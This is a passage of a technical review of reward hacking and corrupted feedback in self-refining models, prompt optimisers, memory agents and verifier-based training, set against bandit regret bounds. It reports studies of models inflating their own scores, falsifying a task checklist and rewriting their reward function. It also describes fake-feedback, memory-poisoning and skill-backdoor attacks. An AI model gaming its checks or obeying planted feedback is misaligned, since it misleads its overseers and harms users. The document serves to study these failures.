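In answer refinement, the same language model often writes and judges the answers. Since each revision responds to the judge's comments, the drafts may come to suit the judge better than they suit readers. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to compare a judge's scores over several rounds of revision with human scores based on the same rubric.

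### The essay experiment

Pan and colleagues started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. In each round, a model acting as judge gave the essay written feedback, scores from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail and style, and an overall score. The same model, acting as author, then rewrote the essay. Five rounds produced six versions of each essay, including the original. They ran the loop with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4, and varied whether the author and the judge each saw one or three earlier rounds. This gave four settings and 92 series of essays per model.

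A team of 23 people with humanities backgrounds and an "offline judge" also scored the essays, without influencing the revisions. Three people rated each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same series. The offline judge was the same language model as the online judge inside the loop, but it received one essay at a time and none of the earlier conversation.

With GPT-3.5, the online judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The online judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores throughout. The online judge and the human raters agreed only about grammar, which both rated higher with each revision. On depth, detail and style, the human scores stopped improving after one round or fell in the last few.

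Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and the judge are prone to the same shortcuts because they are the same model. That can't be the whole explanation, since the offline judge is also the same model and agreed with the human raters. The shared conversation seems to matter more. When author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, the online judge's scores clearly diverged from the human ones, and more so with three rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other only one, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones wasn't statistically significant. It is not clear why a mismatch should help.

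GPT-4's online scores were also too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds instead of falling. This may mean stronger models are less prone to the problem, though a comparison of two models on 23 essays is weak evidence.

### Reflection that finds exploits

A model writing an essay can raise its score only through the text, but an agent with access to files can also look for a flaw in the task. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reflecting on low scores leads models to specification gaming, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend.

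In the main test, a model gets a high reward only if it edits a checklist to falsely show research tasks as done. The model sees its reward after each attempt. If the reward is low, it reflects on how to do better and tries again in the same conversation, with no change to its weights.

Without reflection, GPT-4o-mini never falsified the checklist in 10,000 independent trials, and GPT-4o did so in 0.2% of trials. With reflection, GPT-4o-mini falsified it in 2% of runs, and the other models did so in up to 97%. Having several attempts doesn't explain even the 2%. With no cases in 10,000 trials, GPT-4o-mini's true rate without reflection is probably below 0.03%, so ten independent attempts would produce a falsified checklist at most about 0.3% of the time.

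The two GPT-4o models never rewrote their own reward function, the most extreme exploit available, through reflection alone. McKee-Reid and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini on high-scoring attempts from earlier tasks in the series. The trained model very occasionally rewrote the function in two of three training runs when those attempts were produced through reflection, but never when they were single attempts.

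These tasks offered no honest way to get a high reward, so the results show that models can find a rare exploit through reflection, but not how often they would use it if honest work could also earn a high reward. More capable models found the exploit more often and in fewer rounds, whereas in the essay experiment the stronger model did better. These results are compatible because a stronger model may be both a more accurate judge and better at finding the judge's weaknesses.

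### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the essay experiment with human raters on current models. The closest recent work often relies on model judges. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), for example, had GPT-5.5 revise scientific abstracts ten times and used an external language model to assess whether they had improved.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that a judge without a reference answer rewards plausibility, and that a model trained against such a judge learns to give wrong answers that it accepts. When the judge had to write its own answer first, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72% to 1%. This remedy suits questions with a definite answer that the judge can work out, but probably not essays.

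In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an optimiser learned that the judge gave weight to certain keywords and began every explanation with a standard preamble full of them. The developers had tuned this kind of judge on 15 code directories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but across all 54 repositories it agreed only 52% of the time. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that many trained reward models also become less accurate on unfamiliar problems and answer formats.

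Most of the benefit of refinement comes early. *GIER* (2025) refines answers using written quality criteria. One measure of how much relevant evidence the answers cited rose by 8.3%, 5.4% and 1.7% in the first three rounds and by 0.1% in the fourth, then fell by 0.9% in the fifth. The accuracy of the final decisions didn't change. *Writer-R1* (2026) found that creative and practical writing also improved mostly in the first three rounds.

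More rounds of revision can do harm. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that revised arguments until a classifier's rating of their appropriateness stopped rising, which took 11 rounds. Over those rounds, the text became less fluent and moved away from the original argument.

In the most recent of these studies, *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), the average grade rose from 59% to 76%, with 13 points coming from the first revision and 5 from the second. The share of projects that ran from start to finish, which doesn't depend on a grader's opinion, rose only from 73% to 79%. Part of the gain in grades came from extra time and tool calls rather than feedback. Four of the seven models got within three points of their final grade when they had the same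 extra time and tool calls from the start but no feedback.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared how well models and people revised their own first answers. The people improved on all three tasks, by 5% to 18% on average, while no model improved consistently. On a subjective rating task, every model got worse, by 5% to 29%. The strongest model in the study was DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, so newer models may do better.

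Specification gaming has persisted too. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found it in every frontier model tested, most often in Grok 4 and least often in Claude models. In four pairs of open models, the version with reasoning training gamed its tasks 32% to 170% more often than the one without.

### Why refinement is an unusual bandit problem

If each draft is an arm, five rounds of refinement produce five arms, each scored once. The number of arms K then equals the number of rounds T, so the minimum regret, of order √(KT), is as large as the number of rounds. The theorems about UCB and its robust variants therefore give no useful guarantee.

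*ATLAS* (2026) reports that when Self-Refine may stop as soon as the judge accepts an answer, the judge accepts the first draft on most questions. A single false acceptance then makes a wrong draft the final answer.

The corruption also came later than in the attacks on UCB, which concentrated false rewards near the start of a run. GPT-3.5's judge was about right on the original essays and became less accurate as the drafts adapted to it. The weak corruption measure may still be large from the first round, because the judge's error may be very large for some text that nobody has written yet. The strong measure starts small and grows as revision leads the author towards text that the judge overrates.

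Suppose the judge scores each draft only once, with an error of at most ε. If the agent keeps the draft with the highest score, that draft is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the judge can overrate the chosen draft by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε.

An error that is the same for every draft does no harm, because it doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose five revisions have the following true quality on a 10-point scale, and the judge's overrating grows from round to round:

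| Revision | True quality | Judge's error | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | +0.2 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 7.0 | +0.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 6.9 | +0.8 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 6.7 | +1.1 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 6.4 | +1.5 | 7.9 |

The agent keeps the fifth revision, which is the worst. If the judge had overrated all five by 1.5, the agent would have kept the second, which is the best. Repeated grading or extra judges wouldn't remove this kind of error.

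Several results about consistently false scores still apply, because they don't require a long run. It's impossible to tell from the judge's scores alone whether the fifth revision is really the best, just as an agent can't tell a world from its mirror image. Quantilisation helps a little in this example. Choosing at random among the four revisions that score at least 7.5 gives an average quality of 6.75, compared with 6.4 for the top-scoring revision.

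Decoupled feedback seems more promising. The offline judge corresponds to an observer in another state, since the conversation that affected the online judge can't affect it. Scoring the final drafts in a fresh conversation takes little compute and would probably have revealed most of the inflation in the GPT-3.5 essays, but it wouldn't reveal a wrong answer that the model would score highly in any conversation.

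An arm can also be a fixed number of revisions. An agent that handles many similar tasks and revises each answer five times has six arms, from zero revisions to five, and every task provides a draft for each arm. If the difference in quality between two versions has a standard deviation of 1 point, human ratings on 100 tasks would measure the average difference to within about 0.1 points. For GPT-3.5's essays, such an audit would probably have supported stopping after one or two rounds.

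### Learning from comments instead of scores

Theorists have begun to prove regret bounds for agents that learn from written feedback. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) study an agent that never sees its reward. It takes an action, reads a comment and considers hypotheses, expressed in words, about how the task works. Each hypothesis determines the reward of every action and the comments the agent should expect.

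Their algorithm, HELiX, repeats these steps:

1. Measure how badly each hypothesis fits the comments so far, and discard those that fit clearly worse than the best one.
2. If one action is the best under every remaining hypothesis, take it.
3. Otherwise, find the hypothesis that promises the highest reward and take the action that is best under it.

With N meaningfully different hypotheses, regret is of order

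T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √D

up to further logarithmic factors. D, the transfer eluder dimension, measures how little the comments reveal about rewards. It is the length of the longest series of actions in which, before each action, two hypotheses can still fit the earlier comments and yet disagree about that action's reward. The table shows how D falls as feedback becomes more informative, for a problem with ten steps and four options at each step.

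| Feedback on a solution | Approximate D |
|---|---|
| Whether it is entirely correct | 1 million |
| Position of the first mistake | 40 |
| Correction of the first mistake | 10 |
| The complete correct solution | 1 |

The bound assumes that the agent knows what reward each hypothesis implies, that it can check whether a comment fits a hypothesis, and that the comments are unbiased, so that on average no hypothesis fits them better than the true one. The bound still holds with occasional misreadings if they cancel out.

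Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the first assumption holds only approximately. If the agent's idea of the reward is off by at most δ, HELiX may overrate the action it takes by δ and underrate the best one by δ. This can add up to 2δ to the loss in every round, so regret gains a term of order δT. In the running example, a δ of 0.05 would allow a loss of 0.1 per run, which is the entire gap between the best prompt and the others. Errors in checking the comments can add even more loss. An average error of Δ adds a loss of order √Δ per round, so an error of 0.01 adds about 0.1, ignoring constants.

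A model that judges itself is unlikely to meet these conditions. The limit δ has to hold for every action, including drafts the model writes as it adapts to the judge. If the judge habitually praises certain phrases, that bias doesn't cancel out. HELiX also discards hypotheses permanently, so a few misleading early comments could eliminate the true one, much as false scores can make arm elimination drop the best arm.

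The experiments used much more reliable feedback, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet played Battleship and Minesweeper, where the game itself reports each hit, miss or mine. HELiX collected more reward than a version of the model that considered one hypothesis at a time, but used about four times as many tokens. In ten Battleship games that the researchers checked by hand, the true hypothesis was among the candidates in about 96% of steps. The practical version of HELiX asks the model for new hypotheses in every round, so a discarded hypothesis can return.

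### Misleading comments in model selection

*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) treats helping a user choose a language model from a large pool as a dueling bandit problem. In each round, the user compares answers from two models and may add a comment such as "I want a cheaper model". Another language model identifies which candidates match the comment, and CUPID adds a bonus to those candidates' UCB scores.

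Let mₜ be the bonus of the best model in round t minus the largest bonus of any other model. Up to logarithmic factors, regret is at most of order

√(T·γ) − Σₜ mₜ + 2·Σₜ νₜ

Here γ measures how much there is to learn about the pool, and νₜ is the error caused by uncertainty about what the user wants. A helpful comment makes mₜ positive and lowers the bound, while a misleading one makes mₜ negative, and the harm it does is added to the other terms.

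An additive term can still be large. If the comments favour the wrong model by 0.05 in each of 2,000 rounds, they add 100 to the bound. CUPID reduces the bonus as the candidates' scores converge, but never below a small minimum, so misleading comments in every round can make the bound grow linearly with T. This matters less for CUPID's intended use, since a user choosing a model will rarely make more than a few dozen comparisons.

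Nguyen and colleagues tested adversarial, repetitive and meaningless comments in searches for the best model at competition mathematics, which lasted up to ten rounds. Models selected using CUPID scored an average of 79 out of 100, while those selected using epsilon-greedy averaged 72.

The bound assumes that the comparisons are genuine, because they have to correct errors in the comments. When a model judges its own drafts, the comparisons and comments come from the same source. A judge biased toward longer answers will choose the longer draft and also suggest adding detail, so neither the comparison nor the comment corrects the other.

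### Regret for agents that keep their lessons

Some agents store lessons from past tasks and reuse them, so a false score can affect more than one answer. In *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) study agents that write reusable instructions, called cards, and choose among them. They compare the agent with other complete procedures, each run from the start and subject to the effects of its own choices. Ordinary regret would miss some of these effects, because a different early choice might have led to different feedback and cards.

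For regret to grow more slowly than the number of tasks, every attempt must have at least some fixed probability ρ > 0 of producing a suitable card that the agent validates and keeps. The probability that k attempts all fail is then at most (1 − ρ)^k. If ρ is 0.2, this is 11% after ten attempts and about 1% after 20. But if the agent validates its own cards and always rejects a certain kind of good one, ρ can be zero, in which case more attempts don't help. Any remaining shortfall in the quality of the cards must also shrink towards zero, since a constant shortfall of δ per task again adds δT to the regret over T tasks.

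Separately, the scores that the agent accepts for each card must average to the card's true loss. Suppose a card fails on half of its tasks, and the agent records 90% of its successes but only 30% of its failures. The card appears to fail only a quarter of the time, even though every recorded score is accurate. Li and colleagues exclude such selective records unless someone proves a correction for them.

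They also construct an agent that satisfies all the conditions. Its regret is at most about 27 over 110 tasks and 270 over 10,100 tasks, while an agent that never reflects loses 1 on every task. The researchers checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. This confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that any particular language agent satisfies those assumptions.

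A self-judging agent that records every score could trivially satisfy the condition on scores if its designer defined the loss by those scores. The theorem would then bound regret only on observed rewards. GPT-3.5's last round of essay revisions could count as a success by that measure even though the human scores fell, because the online judge's scores stayed high.

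## Prompt optimisers given false scores

When GPT-3.5's judge overrated an essay, the damage was limited to that essay. But a prompt optimiser turns its scores into standing instructions, so a false score can affect every later task. Researchers have recently given such optimisers false scores on purpose, and the results allow a rough comparison with the bounds in which loss grows in proportion to corruption.

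### From scores to instructions

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, describe the most common kind of loop:

1. Run the current prompt on a small batch of tasks.
2. Put each task, the model's answer and an evaluation of that answer into a text. The evaluation can be a score, a comment or the correct answer.
3. Ask a language model how the answers should change to get a better evaluation.
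4. Ask it how the prompt should change to produce such answers.
5. Have it rewrite the prompt, and return to step 1.

TextGrad, a widely used optimiser, treats the advice from steps 3 and 4 as a "textual gradient", by analogy with the numerical gradients used to adjust a neural network's weights. Some optimisers add a validation check. They write several new prompts, test them on separate tasks, and keep the best one only if it beats the current prompt.

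The validation check is a small bandit problem in which the arms are a few prompts, each with an average score that false scores can shift. In the rewriting step, a model reads the score as part of a text, so there are no arms with averages to shift and the step is not a bandit problem. An optimiser without a validation check never compares the scores of two prompts.

### Attacks through the score and through the queries

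*Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh et al., 2026) tested whether an attacker can use this loop to make a model less safe. GPT-4.1 answered the queries and rewrote the system prompt, which started as one sentence telling it to be a helpful assistant. The queries came from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, with 100 for optimisation and 300 for testing. Each run had 50 steps of 10 queries. A reward model scored the answers for helpfulness, and the optimiser tried to raise that score.

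The attack success rate is the share of the 300 test requests that the model answered harmfully. The main result for each run is the highest rate at any step minus the rate before optimisation. (Some changes differ by a point from the other columns because of rounding.)

| What the optimiser received | Rate before | Highest rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries, genuine helpfulness scores | 7% | 5% | −2 |
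| Harmful queries, genuine correctness scores | 8% | 27% | +18 |
| Harm scores in place of helpfulness scores | 7% | 54% | +48 |
| Harm scores, with the optimiser Trace | 8% | 53% | +45 |
| Harm scores, with GPT-5.1 | 1% | 24% | +24 |
| Fake feedback inside the queries | 7% | 30% | +23 |
| Fake feedback, with 10% of the data poisoned | 8% | 18% | +10 |
| Fake feedback, with the highlighting defence | 7% | 15% | +7 |

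Harmful queries alone made the model slightly safer. After the first batch, the optimiser wrote safety rules into the prompt, although its instructions mentioned only helpfulness. Even without tampering, scoring the answers for correctness raised the rate by 18 points, probably because that score depends less on safety.

The largest increase came from replacing the score itself. The optimiser still had instructions to improve helpfulness, but the score it received measured how harmful the answers were. The worst of the resulting prompts told the model to ignore its safety rules. This result doesn't test the regret bounds, because they allow any loss when every score is false.

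The fake-feedback attack requires only the ability to submit queries. The attacker adds text that looks like an evaluation, with high marks for requests likely to get harmful answers and low marks for the others. The reward model's scores reach the optimiser unaltered, but the optimiser also reads the fake marks in the same batch and apparently treats them as real.

The highlighting defence shows where each query begins and ends, so that the optimiser can recognise the fake marks as part of the query. It reduced the increase from 23 points to 7, and the average helpfulness score rose from 0.57 to 0.61, the same as without an attack. Robust bandit algorithms have no counterpart to this defence, because in a bandit problem it is always clear which number is the reward. Highlighting also can't help when the score itself is false.

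### A tenth of the poison and two fifths of the effect

A developer might notice training data that consists entirely of harmful requests, so Zhao and colleagues also tried a mix with 90% of the queries from another, mostly harmless dataset and 10% from HarmBench.

If the loss were proportional to the corruption, a tenth of the poison would cause about a tenth of the full attack's 23-point increase, or about 2 points. The actual increase was 10 points, about two fifths of the full attack's. Measured from the run without an attack, which was at −2 points, the increases were 12 and 25 points, so a tenth of the poison caused nearly half the full effect.

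Batch size may explain part of this. The optimiser reads ten queries at a time, so if 10% of queries are poisoned, a random batch has a 65% chance of containing at least one. If one poisoned query were enough to produce a bad instruction, the damage would depend on the share of batches containing a poisoned query rather than the share of queries poisoned.

Even taken at face value, the result doesn't contradict the bounds. They are upper limits with unspecified constants, and a constant of 4 or 5 would be large enough to allow this result. The damage also has a maximum, so a curve that rises steeply and then flattens is compatible with a limit proportional to C.

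The comparison is also weak evidence because it lacks a control. In the run without an attack, harmful queries prompted the optimiser to write safety rules. A mostly harmless mix contains fewer queries that would prompt such rules, so optimising for helpfulness might weaken refusals even without fake feedback. If a clean run on the same mix had raised the rate by 7.5 points, the attack would have added 2.5, a tenth of its full effect. Zhao and colleagues report no such run. They also don't specify whether the harmless queries carried fake low marks, as low-risk queries did in the full attack. If so, all of the data was poisoned.

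The highest of 50 rates can also come from a brief spike. For the runs with harm scores, the paper also lists the average score over the run, which was 0.18 with TextGrad, 0.08 with Trace and 0.02 with GPT-5.1. The starting values match the attack success rates, so the two measures are probably the same or nearly the same. If they are, the rate with Trace peaked at 53% but averaged only 8%, the same as before optimisation. Regret depends on the average, so the Trace run would have had almost no regret. The optimised prompts also suggest the damage came and went. After one pass through the training queries, the prompt made the score the only limit on what the model could answer, but after the next pass it again allowed the model to refuse some dangerous requests.

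Each result comes from a single run, and prompt optimisation is erratic even with accurate scores. In *STEVE* (2026), for example, feedback drawn only from correct answers left a prompt worse than it started. Unsafe answers also don't necessarily mean high regret. If the true reward is helpfulness, the full attack lowered it by only 0.04 points on average.

A better test would keep the queries the same, vary only the share with fake feedback, run each level several times, and average the results over all steps. If the results changed roughly in proportion to the share of fakes, they would fit the additive bounds. A jump between 0% and 10% would suggest that one convincing fake per batch is enough to mislead the optimiser. Putting fakes only in the first few batches would show how long the damage lasts in an optimiser that keeps only its current prompt.

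### Damage without false scores, and false answers without damage

Fake feedback doesn't change the reward model's score, so clipping or trimming the scores wouldn't help. If that score counts as the observed reward, the corruption budget C is zero however many queries the attacker poisons. But the optimiser interprets the feedback and may rewrite the whole prompt in response to one sentence in a batch, so that sentence's effect isn't limited in the way a single false score's effect on an average is.

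Melcer and colleagues optimised prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operators. In some runs, they gave the optimiser a wrong reference answer for every training question, and they found no significant loss of accuracy on the test questions. With 30 trials per setup, each comparison had about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so they could easily have missed a small one.

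They think the optimiser mostly learns about answer formats and general methods, such as reasoning step by step, and rarely learns anything from a particular question. Wrong answers to unrelated questions have no lesson in common. The false scores in the HarmBench experiment all erred in the same direction, and a model can easily summarise them as an instruction to refuse less often. As with panels of judges, the direction of the errors seems to matter more than their number.

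False feedback even improved one prompt. In the logic puzzles, "unknown" is sometimes the right answer, but Claude gave it far too often. A critic model's feedback wrongly stated that one puzzle had a definite solution, and the optimiser then added an instruction never to settle for "unknown" too early. This instruction raised accuracy.

Melcer and colleagues found a sign of harm when they also put wrong answers into the validation check, but only on the arithmetic tasks and with five trials per setup. The validation check is the part of the loop most like a bandit problem, so the theory would predict harm there.

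Accurate scores can also mislead an optimiser. In *GEPA-Curator*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the optimiser GEPA 16 web tasks that a better prompt could solve, mixed with other tasks. GEPA reached nearly perfect accuracy on the 16 when the other tasks were easy, but never solved more than 12 of them when the others were impossible or had inconsistent results. The failures on the impossible tasks were genuine. In a bandit problem, a task that every prompt fails lowers every prompt's average equally, so the ranking doesn't change. But an optimiser that reflects on failures looks for a fault in the prompt and may change something that worked.

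A validation check doesn't fully prevent this. Yu and colleagues point out that average scores are noisy, so some bad rewrites still pass, and that the check comes too late to improve the rewrite. They added a model that reads each task's history and leaves out tasks that seem unlikely to be informative.

On tasks from GitLab, a code-hosting site, where a model judged the results, this selection raised the success rate from 82.8% to 84.2%. A simple rule that skipped tasks after three successes or three failures in a row reached only 81.8%. These differences are small compared with the variation between evaluations, but they fit the explanation that an unreliable judge and a difficult but learnable task produce similar scores, and that only the text of the attempts can distinguish them. On AppWorld, a benchmark with cleaner scoring, the simple rule did slightly better than this selection.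 So text makes an optimiser easier to mislead, but it can also help to identify unreliable scores, which a learner that sees only numbers cannot do.

### Poisoned memories and skills

Many agents store memories of past tasks, or reusable instructions called skills, and look them up when a new task seems similar. Some 2026 studies of these agents varied the amount of poisoned data.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested an agent that answers questions about medical records. The attacker, an ordinary user, plants memories that lead the agent to open the wrong patient's record. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack worked in 62% of trials when memory held only the two planted entries. When six legitimate memories were already present, so that a quarter of the total were planted, it worked in 7% of trials. If success were proportional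 to the planted share, the rate would have been about 16%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate fell from 53% to zero. Doubling the number of planted memories made no significant difference.

The damage was therefore less than proportional here, whereas it was more than proportional in the HarmBench experiment. The test used only one pair of patients, one question and 50 wordings of the attack, and both models are old. But the mechanism is plausible, because the agent looks up only the three stored entries whose wording is closest to the new question, and legitimate entries about the same patient often displaced the planted ones.

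A false memory entry's relevance to the query can matter far more than the overall share of false entries. In one set of tests in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a single attack succeeded on 41–74% of related queries, depending on the model, but on at most 1% of unrelated ones. One false entry among thousands may be the only entry on its topic. Similarly, the contamination model requires the limit on corruption to hold for each arm.

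A memory may have little effect even when the agent retrieves it. *MemoryDojo* (2026) gave several models the same poisoned entries. In the memory system Letta, GLM-5.3-Flash retrieved them every time but behaved as the attacker wanted in only 15% of cases. GPT-5.6-Luna retrieved them 72% of the time and complied in 46%.

In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) increased the number of poisoned training tasks from 1 to 40, and attacks on agents' skills generally became more successful. The number of tasks was still a poor predictor of success. With 20 poisoned tasks, success ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the attack method, the agent and the benchmark. For an attack to succeed, the agent must write the bad rule into a skill, load that skill during a later task, follow the rule, and produce the intended result. If each of these four stages succeeds 80% of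 the time, the whole attack succeeds 41% of the time. In one case, changing the poisoned tasks raised the rate at which the rule got into a skill from 40% to 80%, but the agent then never loaded the skill.

Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by only about 1 percentage point on average under the strongest attack, because the bad rule applied only to tasks containing a trigger the attacker chose. Regret measured on ordinary tasks would therefore be close to zero, and auditing those tasks would probably miss the problem. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *SkillPoison* that agents rejected 24 of 36 attempts with earlier methods and fully adopted only 3. But they also found that harmful skills can form even when every recorded success is genuine.

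Memories can also go wrong without an attacker. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied agents that grade their own past answers and store the grades. Wrong answers tend to get inflated grades, which makes the agent more likely to rely on them. In one version of their model, the agent picks a memory with grade Q with a probability proportional to

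e^(Q/τ)

where a smaller τ means a stronger preference for high grades. Correct memories have a grade of 1, and wrong ones have a grade of b instead of the 0 they deserve. The inflation then multiplies the influence of wrong memories by up to e^(b/τ).

Suppose 10 of 100 memories are wrong and τ is 0.25. With honest grades, the agent picks a wrong memory 0.2% of the time. This rises to 1.5% with b = 0.5 and to 10% with b = 1, so doubling the size of the false grades makes the agent pick wrong memories almost seven times as often. The harm grows much faster than the corruption until the agent no longer distinguishes right from wrong memories.

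The agent that Asadolahi and colleagues tested looked up memories by similarity, so this formula doesn't describe it directly. False grades can still harm it, because the agent sees each memory's grade and relies more on a wrong memory when its grade is high. On a benchmark for writing database queries, the agent was right 52.4% of the time without a memory, 54.0% with self-graded memories and 56.9% after a correction that lowered suspicious grades without using the right answers. Self-graded memory was therefore still better than none, but the false grades removed more than half of the gain that the corrected memories gave.

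## Training model weights with a faulty verifier

A developer can delete a false grade from an agent's memory, but training on a false reward leaves no entry to delete, because the reward only makes some kinds of answer slightly more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is now the usual way to train models to reason. A program called the verifier checks each answer, for instance by comparing it with an answer key or running unit tests, and training reinforces the answers that pass. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and concluded that the kind of mistake matters more than how often it happens.

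### From verdicts to updates

Most RLVR training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. One update has four steps:

1. Sample a group of answers to the same question, say eight.
2. Give each answer a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
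4. Change the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

If the verifier accepts two of the eight answers, each of those two has an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the other six has about −0.6. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that GRPO replaces this network with the comparison within the group.

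*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) treats every question as a small bandit problem whose arms are the strategies the model might use to answer it. The model pulls each arm with the probability it currently assigns to that strategy. Unlike UCB, GRPO gives no bonus to rarely tried arms, so a strategy the model never samples stays undiscovered.

### The direction of learning

Let p be the share of the model's answers that are wrong. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability FP (false positive) and rejects a right one with probability FN (false negative). Define

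J = 1 − FP − FN

This is Youden's index, a measure from medical testing. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The average reward is then

q = (1 − FN)(1 − p) + FP·p = 1 − FN − J·p

and its standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). Subtracting q and dividing by σ gives an average advantage of J·p/σ for right answers and −J(1 − p)/σ for wrong ones. The difference between them is J/σ.

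Training acts on the log-odds of a wrong answer, ln(p/(1 − p)). With step size α, the average change in the log-odds per update is −α·p(1 − p)·J/σ. A small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

dp/dt = −α · (J/σ) · [p(1 − p)]²

Every factor on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J alone determines whether p rises or falls. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, p moves only by chance, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. With several correct and several wrong strategies, the equation gains another positive factor, which doesn't affect the direction. Among the correct strategies, the one most common at the start eventually displaces the others.

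Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate": as long as J is positive, errors slow learning but don't change where it ends. The late stage depends on the type of error. If the verifier never rejects right answers, the share of wrong answers falls as 4/(α²·J·t²) after t updates. Otherwise it falls only as

√(FN(1 − FN)) / (α·J·t)

Suppose FP is 0.1 and FN is 0.2, so J is 0.7. Rad and colleagues describe the slowdown as roughly 1/J, which would be 1.4 here. That is right when half the answers are wrong, but solving the equation from that point shows that the slowdown grows as the share of wrong answers falls. Reaching 10% wrong answers takes 1.7 times as many updates as with a perfect verifier, reaching 1% takes 3.3 times as many, and reaching 0.1% takes about nine times as many. With a perfect verifier, rewards barely vary near the end of training, so dividing by their standard deviation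 amplifies the few remaining failures. With the faulty verifier, false rejections keep the standard deviation at about 0.4, so this amplification disappears.

Many developers also penalise the model for moving away from a reference model. The reward and the penalty then balance at a nonzero share of wrong answers that depends on J, so verifier errors also lower the final accuracy, however long training lasts.

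### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with 10,239 Python problems for training and 594 for validation. They randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts, used groups of eight answers and no penalty, and trained for 1,410 updates. The table shows the share of validation problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs. The untrained model solved about 13%.

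| J | FP | FN | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The direction changes at J = 0, as predicted, and the gains for positive J are roughly proportional to it. This is consistent with slower learning towards the same end point, but Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the runs were too short to show that they would all reach it.

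The two runs at J = 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to the late-stage rates, but those rates imply the opposite, that learning should finish faster without false negatives. The full equation does explain the result, because it predicts that the run with only false negatives learns about twice as fast when about 85% of answers are wrong.

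It fails badly at J = −0.1, where it predicts a loss of about half a point but the actual loss was 12.6. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote longer answers, which the training software cut off and scored as zero. Those zero scores would have pushed J further down.

In other experiments, tolerance for wrong rewards depended heavily on the model. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 after training with rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers flipped 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4. In another study, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Training in that study ran for a fixed time with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the theory predicts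 some loss.

### Why this doesn't contradict the corruption bounds

At FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.2, about one verdict in six is false. That makes about 320 false results in the running example, so many that a regret bound proportional to the corruption budget guarantees nothing. But if the errors are random, the agent can still find the best prompt. Random errors turn a true pass rate r into FP + J·r, so the best prompt appears to pass 59% of its runs and the others 52%. Every gap shrinks by the factor J, but the order stays the same. The agent needs about twice as many runs, a factor of 1/J², to tell the prompts apart.

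An adversary who chooses which way to falsify each prompt's results needs far fewer errors to hide this gap. About 9% contamination is enough. The corruption bounds have to cover that adversary, whereas Rad and colleagues assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is right.

Adding up p over the updates turns their equation into a statement about regret. If J is positive, regret levels off when FN is zero and otherwise grows with the logarithm of the number of updates. If J is zero or negative, regret grows linearly. These results describe the average path and aren't guaranteed for a single run, in which chance can eliminate a good strategy early.

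### A wrong strategy that always passes

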